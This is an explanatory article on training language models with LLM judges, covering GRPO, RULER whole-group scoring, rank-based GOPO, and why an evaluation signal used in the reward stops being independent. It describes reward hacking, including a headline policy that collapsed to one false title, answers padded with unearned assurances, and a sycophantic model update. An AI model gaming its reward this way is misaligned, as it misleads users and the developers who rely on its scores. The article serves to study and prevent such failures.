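# Reinforcement learning with LLM judges that rank groups of rollouts, and keeping the evaluation signal out of the reward

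## How a judge's comparison of several answers becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with an LLM judge trains a language model on tasks whose answers no program can check. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a second language model (the LLM judge) scores or ranks them, and an optimiser updates the first model to make answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The method developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores come from a model trained on people's preferences.

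A judge's score is a stand-in for the quality that developers want, and training raises the score whether or not that quality improves. Developers who then measure the model with the same judge cannot easily tell whether the model has improved or has only adapted to the judge. As a rule of thumb, they should therefore not reward a model with the test they will later use to measure it. How far this rule holds, and what a judge kept out of training can establish, depends a good deal on how training uses the scores.

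### Policy, rollout and reward

The *policy* is the language model being trained. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and samples one. A *rollout* is one complete attempt the policy makes at a prompt or task, including any tool calls. The *reward* is a number attached to the finished rollout.

A policy gradient method turns rewards into changes of the model's parameters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces the idea to one line:

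change in parameters ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(token | text so far)

The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. Ψ measures how well the attempt turned out. A positive Ψ makes the token more likely, a negative Ψ makes it less likely, and the size of Ψ determines the size of the change.

The raw reward is a poor choice for Ψ. If a judge scores every answer between 0.6 and 0.9, every answer gets a positive push, and the policy learns only from the small differences between pushes. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward for that prompt. A baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates much less noisy. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the rollout did than expected.

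Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a value model, a separate network that predicts the reward and is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removed this network. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an algorithm with access to the true value function.

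### One step of GRPO

The policy first samples a group of G rollouts for one prompt. Shao and colleagues drew 64 per question. A reward model, a judge or a rule then gives each rollout a reward, r₁ to r_G, and the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of rollout i receives the same advantage Aᵢ, so the update reinforces a weak sentence in a winning answer along with the rest of it. This error averages out only over many groups in which the sentence also appears in losing answers.

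Next comes a limit on the size of the change. One batch of rollouts often serves for several updates, and after the first of them the policy no longer matches the version that wrote the rollouts. For each token the optimiser tracks the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability at sampling time, and it maximises

min( ρ·Aᵢ , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. Take ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage. Once the token's probability has risen by more than 20%, the expression goes flat and the push stops. With a negative advantage the push stops once the probability has fallen by more than 20%. A token that has moved the wrong way still receives the full correction. Shao and colleagues made a single update per batch, in which case ρ equals 1 and the clip has nothing to do.

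The last term is a penalty that limits how far the policy drifts over the whole run. The objective subtracts β times an estimate of the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's probability distribution differs from a reference model's. The reference model is a frozen copy of an earlier policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. If q is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the estimate is q − log q − 1. This is zero where the two models agree and about 0.19 where the policy gives the token twice the probability that the reference model does. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04. The complete objective averages the clipped term minus the penalty over the tokens of each rollout, and then over the group.

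### What three scores turn into

Suppose a judge scores three answers to one prompt. The table gives the advantages for three possible sets of scores.

| Judge's scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.327 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.54, 0.50, 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.033 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.356 | +0.84, +0.56, −1.40 |

(The standard deviation here divides the summed squares by three, the size of the group. Software that divides by two instead gives ±1.00 in the first two rows.)

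Adding 0.05 to every score in a row, or halving every score, doesn't change the advantages. A judge that is lenient with every answer therefore trains the policy exactly as a harsh one does, as long as the gaps between the answers' scores keep the same proportions. Nobody needs to calibrate the judge's scale.

In the second row, the judge found hardly any difference between the three answers, yet the update is as strong as in the first row, where the judge found a large one. If a gap of 0.04 is no more than the judge's own randomness, the update trains the policy on that randomness at full strength. The third row has the same order as the first, but the middle answer now gets a clear positive push instead of none, because the update depends on the spacing between scores as well as their order.

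A judge's leniency cancels out only if it raises every rollout's score equally. Suppose three answers are equally good and worth 0.5 each, but one ends with a claim that every figure was double-checked, and the judge adds 0.2 for it. The scores are then 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, and the advantages are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. A bonus of 0.002 would have produced the same advantages, so when the answers are otherwise equal, even a tiny preference of the judge determines the entire update.

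When all scores are equal there is nothing above or below the mean, and the group contributes no learning.

### The parts that later practice drops

Division by the standard deviation has drawn the most criticism. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, because their scores vary little. The paper also objects to dividing by each rollout's own length, which penalizes a long bad answer less per token than a short one and so moves the policy towards long bad answers. Its proposed fix, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. A judge's overall leniency still cancels, but the scale of its scores now affects the advantages. In the example above, they become +0.4, 0 and −0.4 for the first row and +0.04, 0 and −0.04 for the second, so the first judge's scores have ten times the effect.

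In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with competition mathematics, answers kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Under Dr. GRPO they did not, and wrong answers became considerably shorter. Lambert notes that when only one rollout in many gets a question right, the rewards also have a small spread. Without dividing by that spread, the rare success counts for less, though it may be the most useful example in the batch.

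*DAPO* (2025), another widely used variant, keeps the division by the standard deviation but excludes groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. It also averages over all tokens in a group, sets a looser clipping limit on upward changes than on downward ones, and has no KL term. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, point out that the three algorithms differ largely in how they use the standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO excludes groups where it is zero.

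The practical effect may be small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared Dr. GRPO with the standard version on school mathematics, using a one-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for the standard version, a gap no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. The runs lasted only 80 steps, and the reward was a check of the final answer. The result is weak evidence about judges, because their fine-grained scores contain a kind of noise that a right-or-wrong check does not.

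Dropping the KL penalty is now common, but whether this is justified depends on the source of the reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* justifies it on the grounds that the rewards come from rule-based checkers. A learned reward model is accurate only near its training text, so its scores mean little once the policy's outputs move far from that text. A rule that compares a final answer with the correct one does not have this problem. This reasoning does not apply to an LLM judge. In *Lecture 3* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert calls the penalty critical wherever the reward is a learned proxy.

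The experimental support for that advice is mixed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against LLM judges without the KL penalty because it had not improved performance. When they restored it, the policies still gained score while losing quality. It would be unwise to rely on the KL penalty as the main protection.

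### Why some tasks need a judge, and three ways of judging

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem against the correct one, and it can run tests on computer code. No comparable check exists for an essay, a piece of advice or a summary, where many different answers are good and the faults are matters of degree. People can grade such answers, but not as fast as training requires. Shao and colleagues had about 144,000 questions, and 64 answers to each would be about 9.2 million answers to grade. A model therefore has to do the grading. It may be a reward model, trained to output a single number, or a general language model with written instructions, which often include a *rubric*, a list of criteria that may be weighted.

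Shao and colleagues thought their algorithm, GRPO, suited reward models because it compares answers to the same question, and developers usually train reward models on such comparisons.

In *pointwise* judging, the judge scores one rollout at a time. Liu and colleagues used whole-number scores from 0 to 9 and took the average, weighted by the judge's probability for each number, as the reward. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 yields 7.4. This finer scale helps because whole numbers would often tie, and tied groups carry no signal. The weakness of pointwise judging is that each rollout is scored in a separate call, so if the judge is more generous in one call than in the next, the difference changes the gaps between scores.

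In *pairwise* judging, the judge sees two rollouts and picks the better one. Each rollout's reward is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against the rest of the group. With three rollouts and a consistent judge, the win rates are 1, ½ and 0, and the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, regardless of how much the answers differ in quality. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. Eight rollouts make 28 pairs, whereas pointwise judging needs only eight calls. Liu and colleagues found training with a pairwise judge roughly six times slower.

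The average win rate over a group is always one half, since every win is another rollout's loss. The average training reward therefore stays flat whether the policy gets better or worse. To measure progress, Liu and colleagues had to compare the policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In *whole-group* judging, the judge reads all the rollouts in one prompt and scores or orders them together, as in the RULER reward function. Each group needs only one call, and all its scores come from the same reading, but the judge has to process a longer prompt.

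### Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

A *proxy reward* is a reward that training increases in place of the quality we actually want. Every judge's score is a proxy reward. Shao and colleagues acknowledged that the reward can be wrong even in mathematics. They noted that algorithms of this family rely fully on the reward signal, yet about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated collection of worked solutions, are wrong.

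*Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward without raising the quality it stands for. The assurance about double-checked figures in the example above would be reward hacking if the policy learned to append it to every answer. In *Over Optimization*, a later chapter of the book, Lambert describes long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than shorter ones, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because an accident in the reward model's training makes them score well. Despite the name, reward hacking requires no intent. The policy samples a wide range of answers, some contain whatever the judge overrates, and those score above their group's mean.

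Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law*, which Lambert traces to Hoskin (1996), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is a little too strong for training runs, where the proxy and the quality usually rise together at first, and the quality falls later while the proxy keeps rising. A moderate amount of training against an imperfect judge can therefore improve a model.

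### Overfitting and over-optimisation

In machine learning, the standard precaution against overrating a model is to test it on examples it did not see in training. This detects *overfitting*, in which the model memorises its training examples. An overfitted model scores well on those examples and badly on new ones, and because both scores use the same measure, the gap between them exposes the problem.

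*Over-optimisation* is a different failure. The policy becomes better at earning the proxy reward, even on prompts it has never seen, but the quality of its answers does not improve. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert calls this a problem of measurement, not generalisation.

| | Judge used in training, old prompts | Same judge, new prompts | Actual quality, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | rises | stalls or falls | stalls or falls |
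| Over-optimisation | rises | rises | rises, then falls |

Liu and colleagues produced the second pattern under controlled conditions. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as a gold-standard judge to label answers by quality. They trained smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models on those labels, then used the smaller judges to train three policies. Here the *training judge*, whose verdicts become the reward, is a small Qwen3 model, and the *reference judge*, used only to measure the policy, is gpt-oss-120b. They scored the policies at intervals on 1,000 prompts not used in training.

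When the training judges scored answers directly, without reasoning first, they eventually gave most of the policies 9 out of 9 on the new prompts. The reference judge's scores rose, peaked and then fell for every policy, whatever the size of the training judge. Larger training judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. The scores fell even though the largest training judge, with 14 billion parameters, agreed with the reference judge at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That agreement was measured on answers other models had written before the training began, and a policy in training soon writes different kinds of answers.

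Two older experiments that Lambert describes show the same pattern. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a reward model with six billion parameters as a stand-in for human preference and trained policies against smaller imitations of it. Scores from the imitations kept rising, while scores from the large model peaked and then fell. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preference data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used only one of the models as the reward. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in that model's score no longer carried over to the other's. In all of these experiments the independent measure is also a model, so it is another proxy. A fall in its score is good evidence of a problem, but a continued rise would be less conclusive.

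### What a test consists of

An *evaluation signal* consists of the prompts, the criteria, and the judge or checker that applies them to produce a test result. Each part can be *held out*, meaning that it doesn't influence the policy's training, either directly or through another model. Any one part can be shared with the reward while the others are kept separate.

The judge described earlier favors answers that contain assurances, such as a sentence saying the figures were double-checked. If one answer in ten contains that sentence before training and every answer contains it afterwards, with nothing else changed, the judge's average score rises by 0.18. The rise is the same on the training prompts and on any fresh set of comparable prompts, because the same biased judge scores both. A larger test set would only make the estimate of that rise more precise.

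A second judge that did not share the weakness would help, as the second preference model did at Anthropic. But a new judge can still apply the same criterion. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that agreed with nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update within days. According to Lambert's account of the company's post-mortem, part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, the offline benchmarks looked good and people in comparison tests preferred the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but no evaluation in place measured sycophancy. Although the comparison tests used new conversations and human judges, they measured much the same thing as the thumbs ratings, namely whether people liked the answer.

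A test therefore needs more than new prompts to be independent of the reward. If it uses the same judge and criteria as the reward, a good result on unseen prompts rules out memorisation but doesn't show whether the answers have improved or only score higher with that judge.

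## RULER: one judge scores the whole group at once

RULER (Relative Universal LLM-Elicited Rewards) is a reward function in which one LLM judge reads all the rollouts in a group together and scores each one. OpenPipe released it in July 2025 as part of its open-source training library, ART (Agent Reinforcement Trainer). Kyle Corbitt, an OpenPipe co-founder, announced it on Hacker News. He argued that reinforcement learning had spread slowly outside the large laboratories because every new task needs its own reward function, and writing one takes labelled data or expert knowledge.

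### One training step

According to the tool's documentation, OpenPipe's *RULER*, the policy first attempts the same task several times (four in OpenPipe's sample code). For an agent, a rollout is the whole message history, including the system prompt, the user's request, any tool calls and their results, and the final reply. All rollouts in a group start with the same messages, so RULER keeps only one copy of them. With eight rollouts and 2,000 shared tokens, this saves 14,000 tokens.

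The judge then receives all the rollouts in one prompt, along with a rubric. The default rubric is generic, and the judge infers the goal from the agent's system prompt, so the quality of the reward depends on how clearly that prompt states the goal. Developers can write their own rubric. OpenPipe's sample favours concise and clear responses, penalises emojis and informal language, and rewards cited sources. Almost any language model can serve as the judge. The sample code uses OpenAI's o3, but OpenPipe reports that cheaper models such as Qwen3 32B often work well.

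For each rollout, the judge writes a short explanation and then a score from 0 to 1. In OpenPipe's toy example, three rollouts answer a request for a joke about computers. The judge gives 0.9 to a joke about computers always crashing, 0.5 to a weaker pun, and 0.1 to a reply that explains why the sky is blue. GRPO uses these scores unchanged as rewards. If the call to the judge fails, the recommended setting drops the group from training.

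Putting the explanation before the score may not be the best order. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and scientific questions, using judges that checked one answer at a time against a rubric. They evaluated the policies with a larger model that took no part in training. Judges that gave the verdict before the critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, while judges that wrote the critique first did so in three. The advantage was largest with the weaker judge, a three-billion-parameter model, possibly because a mistaken critique leads to a mistaken verdict. The experiment did not include judges that read a whole group, so it is only a reason to try the other order in RULER.

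### How large a group the judge can handle

OpenPipe recommends four to eight rollouts per group and warns, without giving measurements, that very large groups can confuse the judge. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. At 3,000 tokens per rollout, a group that size would put 192,000 tokens into one prompt, and the judge would have to score all 64 answers on a single scale.

Elsewhere on the same page, OpenPipe recommends a larger group to fix inconsistent rankings. The two pieces of advice are compatible up to a point. A larger group makes the baseline steadier, because one misjudged rollout shifts the mean of a group of eight by only an eighth of the error, compared with a quarter in a group of four. But the judge also has more to read, and eventually that difficulty outweighs the gain. Developers have to find where this happens for their own judge and rollout length.

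Judging the whole group at once reduces the number of judge calls. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a more typical rubric method, in which the judge answers one yes-or-no question per criterion for every rollout. With ten criteria and eight rollouts, that method takes 80 short calls, while RULER takes one long call.

### Scores matter as well as ranks

RULER passes its scores to GRPO, which normalises them within each group but preserves their relative spacing. OpenPipe explains the fit between the two by saying that "only the relative rankings matter, not absolute values", which is right about absolute values but overlooks that the spacing matters too.

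In *evaluating your evaluators* (2025), an independent developer describes trying RULER with six judges on a code-writing task. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, a couple of rollouts received 2.0, although the scale ends at 1. ART's developers indicated that this was a bug. The table shows how such an error would affect a group of five with otherwise ordinary scores.

| Rollout | Correct score | Advantage | Score with the bug | Advantage |
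|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | +1.41 | 2.0 | +1.90 |
| Second | 0.8 | +0.71 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.32 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | −0.71 | 0.4 | −0.63 |
| Worst | 0.2 | −1.41 | 0.2 | −0.95 |

The ranking is the same in both cases, but with the bug, the second-best rollout gets no reinforcement and the policy becomes less likely to produce answers like the third. Training on ranks alone would have given the same update both times.

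The spacing between scores can also carry useful information. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that answered true or false on each criterion with judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings, so GRPO had more differences to learn from. Policies trained on ratings had the higher average score in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b. Yet that judge's ratings matched the reference labels less often than its true-or-false verdicts. A finer reward can apparently make up for somewhat less accurate judgments, though several gaps between policies were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

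### The launch results

OpenPipe tested RULER on four tasks that Corbitt called production tasks, including a customer support agent. Corbitt reported that small Qwen 2.5 models trained with RULER and GRPO beat the best prompted frontier model on all four tasks and beat models trained with hand-crafted reward functions on three.

According to the documentation, models trained with RULER "slightly outperform" those trained with hand-crafted rewards on three tasks. Weights & Biases' *RULER*, a product page for a hosted training service that includes the tool, uses the phrase "matching or exceeding", which would allow for ties. Neither the launch post nor the product page describes the hand-crafted rewards, gives the scores, or names the measure used to compare the models.

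What the result means depends heavily on that measure. If OpenPipe scored the models with the hand-crafted reward, the model trained with RULER beat the other model on the reward that model was trained to maximize, which would be impressive. A comparison scored by the RULER judge would show little, since one of the two models was trained to score well with that judge. A separate test, such as the share of customers' problems correctly resolved, would be fair to both.

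RULER's three wins also come from only four tasks. If each task were a coin toss between the two kinds of reward, RULER would still win at least three of the four about 31% of the time. These are the developer's own results, on tasks the developer chose. They make it plausible that a general-purpose judge can replace a hand-written reward without much loss, which would save a good deal of work, but they don't establish that the judge is better.

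### Use by other people

In *ProActor*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the property company Zillow trained an agent that follows a conversation between a customer and a professional and proposes software actions before anyone asks for them. They tried hand-crafted rewards, which compared the agent's actions with reference actions written by another language model. They also tried RULER with its default rubric and with a custom rubric about acting early.

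The hand-crafted reward improved agreement with the reference actions but weakened the timing, while RULER gradually put too much emphasis on timing. Ding and colleagues therefore designed a blended reward in which RULER's share rose from zero to at most 30% during training. Their work shows that people outside OpenPipe could use RULER to change an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't replicate OpenPipe's comparison because the task and the rewards were different.

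*evaluating your evaluators* ran a much smaller test, with 25 programming requests, five rollouts for each, and ten passes over the data. It compared the judges by the average score each awarded during training, on a scale of 0 to 100. The averages ranged from 38.2 for Kimi K2 to 75.4 for the eight-billion-parameter Hermes 2 Pro. They don't show which judge trained the best policy, because each judge graded the policy it had trained, and a lenient judge awards high scores even if the policy learns nothing. The author also tried the Hermes-trained policy on new, harder problems and found that its code ran, unlike some earlier output. This check was informal, but it is better evidence than the averages.

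### What side-by-side judging gains, and the effect of order

Corbitt's main argument for comparing rollouts is that it avoids the calibration problem. The judge scores the whole group in a single reading, so it does not matter if the judge scores one group more generously than another.

A judge that reads the answers in sequence may favour some positions in the list. When a reader asked about this, Corbitt replied that OpenPipe did nothing to address it. He suggested that one could judge each group several times in different orders, and that the bias would be easy to measure from the average score at each position over many runs.

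The measurement works because all the rollouts in a group come from the same policy and prompt. The first is no more likely to be good than the last, so every position should receive the same average score over many groups, and any lasting difference is bias. If scores typically vary by about 0.3, roughly 300 groups are enough to detect a gap of 0.05 between two positions, and most training runs produce that many. Corbitt said he would add the experiment to his list, so OpenPipe had evidently not measured the effect at launch.

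The harm from a position bias depends on its form. Suppose the judge adds a small bonus to whichever rollout comes first. Good and bad answers are equally likely to come first, so over many groups the bonus favours no particular kind of answer. It does add noise, and adds a lot when the rollouts would otherwise score the same, because even a tiny bonus then determines the whole update.

The noise averages out only if the order of the rollouts is unrelated to their content. If a training system listed rollouts in the order they finished, short ones would tend to come first, and a judge that favored the first position would end up favoring short answers. Shuffling the list before judging prevents this. Judging each group a second time in reverse order and averaging the scores also removes any steady drift from the top of the list to the bottom, but it doubles the number of judge calls.

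Even a small error can matter if it reverses the order of two rollouts. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training models for agent tasks, warns that rank reversals can reinforce the worse rollout and suppress the better one. If the judge gives four rollouts 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 but has mixed up the middle two, the worse of those two gets an advantage of +0.45 and the better one gets −0.45.

### When one rollout affects the score of another

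A judge that sees the answers together can also let one answer set the standard for the rest. This is more serious than a position bonus because the effect depends on the answers' content, so it doesn't average out.

A log in *evaluating your evaluators* contains a possible case, in which a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters judged attempts to write a login service on a web server. The first rollout was a short program with the username and password written into the code. It scored 0.4, with the comment that it was very basic. The fifth added user registration, password hashing and protected pages, and scored 1.0 as the closest to production-ready code. According to the author, this program does not run, and it stores passwords as plain text.

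The author guesses that the judge looked for additions and improvements over the first rollout without checking whether the code worked, but a single log cannot confirm this. The judge might have given the fifth program full marks even when scoring it alone, because it failed to detect that the code was broken. Separating the two explanations would require scoring the fifth program alone and again in groups with different neighbours. If its score stayed the same, the neighbours did not cause it.

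Whatever the cause, the policy learns that a longer program with more features earns a higher reward, whether or not it runs. Running the code is a better remedy than moving that rollout to another place in the list, which would not solve the problem if the judge rewards extra features wherever they appear.

### When every rollout is bad

RULER rewards the best rollout in a group even if all of them are poor. The judge may well give them all low scores, a case OpenPipe's troubleshooting advice covers. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so only the differences between scores affect the policy.

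This is often harmless, and it is even useful early in training, because a weak policy improves by building on its least bad attempts. But comparison can correct a fault only while some rollouts are free of it. If all eight answers contain an invented statistic, the judge can't prefer one without it, so the update doesn't discourage inventing statistics. The judge may even give the highest score to the answer with the most convincing invention.

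The average RULER score, like the average win rate in pairwise judging, can stay about the same while the policy improves or declines, so developers need another way to measure progress.

OpenPipe relies on people to check what the judge rewards. In a May 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, Corbitt said they train for 30 or 40 steps, then stop so that the customer can read some high-scoring and low-scoring outputs. If the judge has rewarded the wrong thing, such as answers that are much too long, they rewrite the rubric and start again. This usually takes three to eight rounds, and the full run then lasts hundreds or thousands of steps. A run costs between a few dozen and a few hundred dollars, so they can afford to start again.

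Corbitt considers reward hacking fairly easy to handle in such narrow tasks, because a policy that has found a trick uses it as often as it can, so even a random sample of outputs will reveal it. This argument is convincing for faults visible on the page, such as excessive length, but less so for invented statistics, which look real until somebody checks them.

Whole-group judging also requires the rollouts to start from the same situation. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures luck. For example, a support agent with a patient customer will look better than one with an angry customer. PodRocket's *Why RL Won*, a summary of an interview with Corbitt from October 2025, reports his view that GRPO may be a dead end because it requires parallel rollouts under perfectly reproducible conditions. For a task with live users or a changing database, developers must first build a simulation, and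 the policy may then learn the simulation's quirks.

### How a test enters the reward

Many developers who adopt RULER already have an automatic check for their task, and their rollout code can attach its result as a reward. RULER replaces that reward with the judge's score and logs the original value as a metric called `independent_reward`. The metric is useful as a test as long as it stays out of the reward, because it then measures the policy without training it.

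OpenPipe's documentation also shows how to combine the two:

`traj.reward += traj.metrics["independent_reward"]`

The line adds the logged value to the judge's score for each rollout, which makes the metric part of the training signal. OpenPipe uses "independent" for rewards computed for each rollout without reference to the others. The word does not mean that the metric is independent of training.

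Suppose a support agent has to tell a customer how much money she will get back, and a program checks whether the reply contains the right amount. Of four rollouts, only the third passes.

| | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Advantage from the judge alone | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Test result | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
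| Judge's score plus test result | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Advantage from the sum | +0.12 | −0.35 | +1.50 | −1.27 |

While the test result is only logged, a developer can see that the judge scores two replies with the wrong amount above the only reply with the right one, and that training makes the correct reply less likely. That is a good reason to add the test to the reward. Training then reinforces the correct reply by far the most and the reply the judge scored highest almost not at all, because a pass adds a full point and the judge's scores differ by at most 0.6.

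A smaller weight reduces the test's influence but does not remove it. If a pass counts for 0.1, the judge's order doesn't change, and the advantages are +1.27, +0.35, −0.12 and −1.50. The policy still moves away from the correct reply, but much less than before. The test has no effect when every rollout in a group passes or every one fails, because it adds the same amount to each score.

It is fine to add a test to the reward in this way, and other tools do it too. Hugging Face's documentation for *OpenEnv*, a framework that supplies training environments, includes an example that combines the share of software tests passed with a score for code style. But once the test is part of the reward, a rise in the pass rate from 25% to 90% shows only that the policy has learned to pass the check. Developers can no longer present it as independent evidence that customers get better answers, because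 the policy might have learned to list several possible amounts in every reply, one of which is usually right. To find out whether answers have improved, they need another check that has stayed out of the reward.

In his interview, Corbitt describes a case in which a check became part of the reward. In an early experiment, he trained a policy to write titles for Hacker News stories. Instead of RULER, he used a reward model that he had trained on about 100,000 stories to predict how many upvotes a story would get. The policy improved slowly for about 100 steps, then the average predicted score jumped from around 3 to around 180. The policy was now giving every story the same title, which announced that Google was laying off 75% of its workforce.

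Corbitt discovered this by reading the titles. He then added a second LLM judge that set the reward to zero if the story did not support the title, and the problem went away. But the second judge was now part of the training reward, so its approval alone could not show that later titles were accurate. Someone still had to read them, because the policy might have found misleading titles that this judge missed.

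The same distinction applies to the *ProActor* experiments. Ding and colleagues evaluate their agent partly by whether it acts in time, how often it acts when it shouldn't, and how well its actions match the reference actions. Several of their combined rewards include these same metrics. One adds 0.05 times the timing score to the agreement with the reference actions and subtracts 0.01 times the false-trigger rate. Gains in these metrics on new conversations show that the agent generalizes beyond its training data, but it was also trained to improve them. Policies trained only with RULER's default rubric never received the metrics as a reward, so the metrics are a more independent test of them. This is less clear for the custom rubric, because the judge rewards early action and the timing metric measures much the same thing.

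## Training on ranks instead of scores

RULER passes its scores to GRPO, which preserves the spacing between them. If that spacing is mostly noise, a developer can discard it and train on the order alone. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, February 2026) proposes Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, a version of GRPO that does this.

Only the advantage changes. In a group of G rollouts, the one with the highest reward gets +2, the one with the lowest gets −2, and the rest lie at equal distances in between:

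advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4 / (G − 1)

Rank 1 is the best. In a group of eight rollouts, the advantages from rank 1 to rank 8 are +2.00, +1.43, +0.86, +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2.00, whatever the scores were.

### Why discard the size of the gaps

The argument for GOPO starts from the data used to train reward models, which are pairs of answers with the better one labeled. The labels show which answer should score higher but not by how much, so the order of a reward model's scores deserves more trust than the distances between them.

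*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, ICML 2026) makes the same point with the usual training loss, log(1 + e^−δ), where δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The loss keeps falling as δ grows, so training always pushes the two scores further apart, and the scores have no fixed range. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so they have no fixed zero either.

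This reasoning applies less well to an LLM judge, because its scores can be limited to between 0 and 1. The judge may still score inconsistently within that range.

The table applies GOPO to two of the score sets from the first section.

| Scores | GRPO's advantages | GOPO's advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | +2, 0, −2 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | +0.84, +0.56, −1.40 | +2, 0, −2 |

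When scores are evenly spaced, GOPO's advantages follow the same pattern as GRPO's but are larger. When the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, GOPO loses the information that the middle answer was nearly as good as the best. GRPO reinforces both good answers, while GOPO reinforces only the best and gives the middle one no weight. This discards useful information if the judge was right to score the middle answer 0.8.

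Using ranks helps when the 0.8 is unreliable. If the same judge gave the middle answer 0.6 on a second reading, GRPO's advantage for it would drop from +0.56 to +0.20, while GOPO's would stay at 0 because the answer's rank would not change.

Outliers are a stronger reason to use ranks. Suppose five rollouts get rewards of 3.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 and −1.0. The 3.0 raises the mean to 0.4, so GRPO gives the second-best answer an advantage of about −0.2, and training makes that answer less likely. GOPO gives it an advantage of +1. If one rollout in a group of eight scores far above the other seven, GRPO's advantages approach +2.65 for that rollout and −0.38 for each of the rest, and the differences among the seven shrink toward zero.

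Drifting score ranges are a smaller problem, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which already cancels any stretching of a whole group's scores. Niu and colleagues prove that ranks keep the variance of the reward below 0.25, but this adds little when the algorithm already rescales every group. Ranks mainly add protection against a single extreme score within a group.

Reward models rarely produce ties because they output long decimals, but a judge that scores in whole numbers often does. If the software breaks a tie arbitrarily, two equally good answers in a group of eight end up 0.57 apart, and the policy trains on a difference that doesn't reflect quality. Giving tied answers their average rank avoids this.

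### How well GOPO worked

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. They compared GOPO with ordinary GRPO on summarising posts (the TL;DR dataset), chat (UltraChat) and instruction following. Nearly every run used Skywork, a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, but the smallest chat policy was trained with QRM, which is built on Llama.

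On prompts kept out of training, GOPO reached GRPO's final reward in roughly half the steps. The 8-billion-parameter summariser needed 100 steps instead of 200, and the smallest needed 250 instead of 500. But these scores came from the same reward model that trained the policies, so they show that GOPO raises the proxy reward faster, but not that the summaries are better.

OpenAI's GPT-5, which supplied none of the reward, judged the quality of the answers. It compared answers from the two policies in random order on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. The table shows how often GOPO won at the end of training, with a sampling temperature of 0.5.

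| Policy | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 billion | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.56 |

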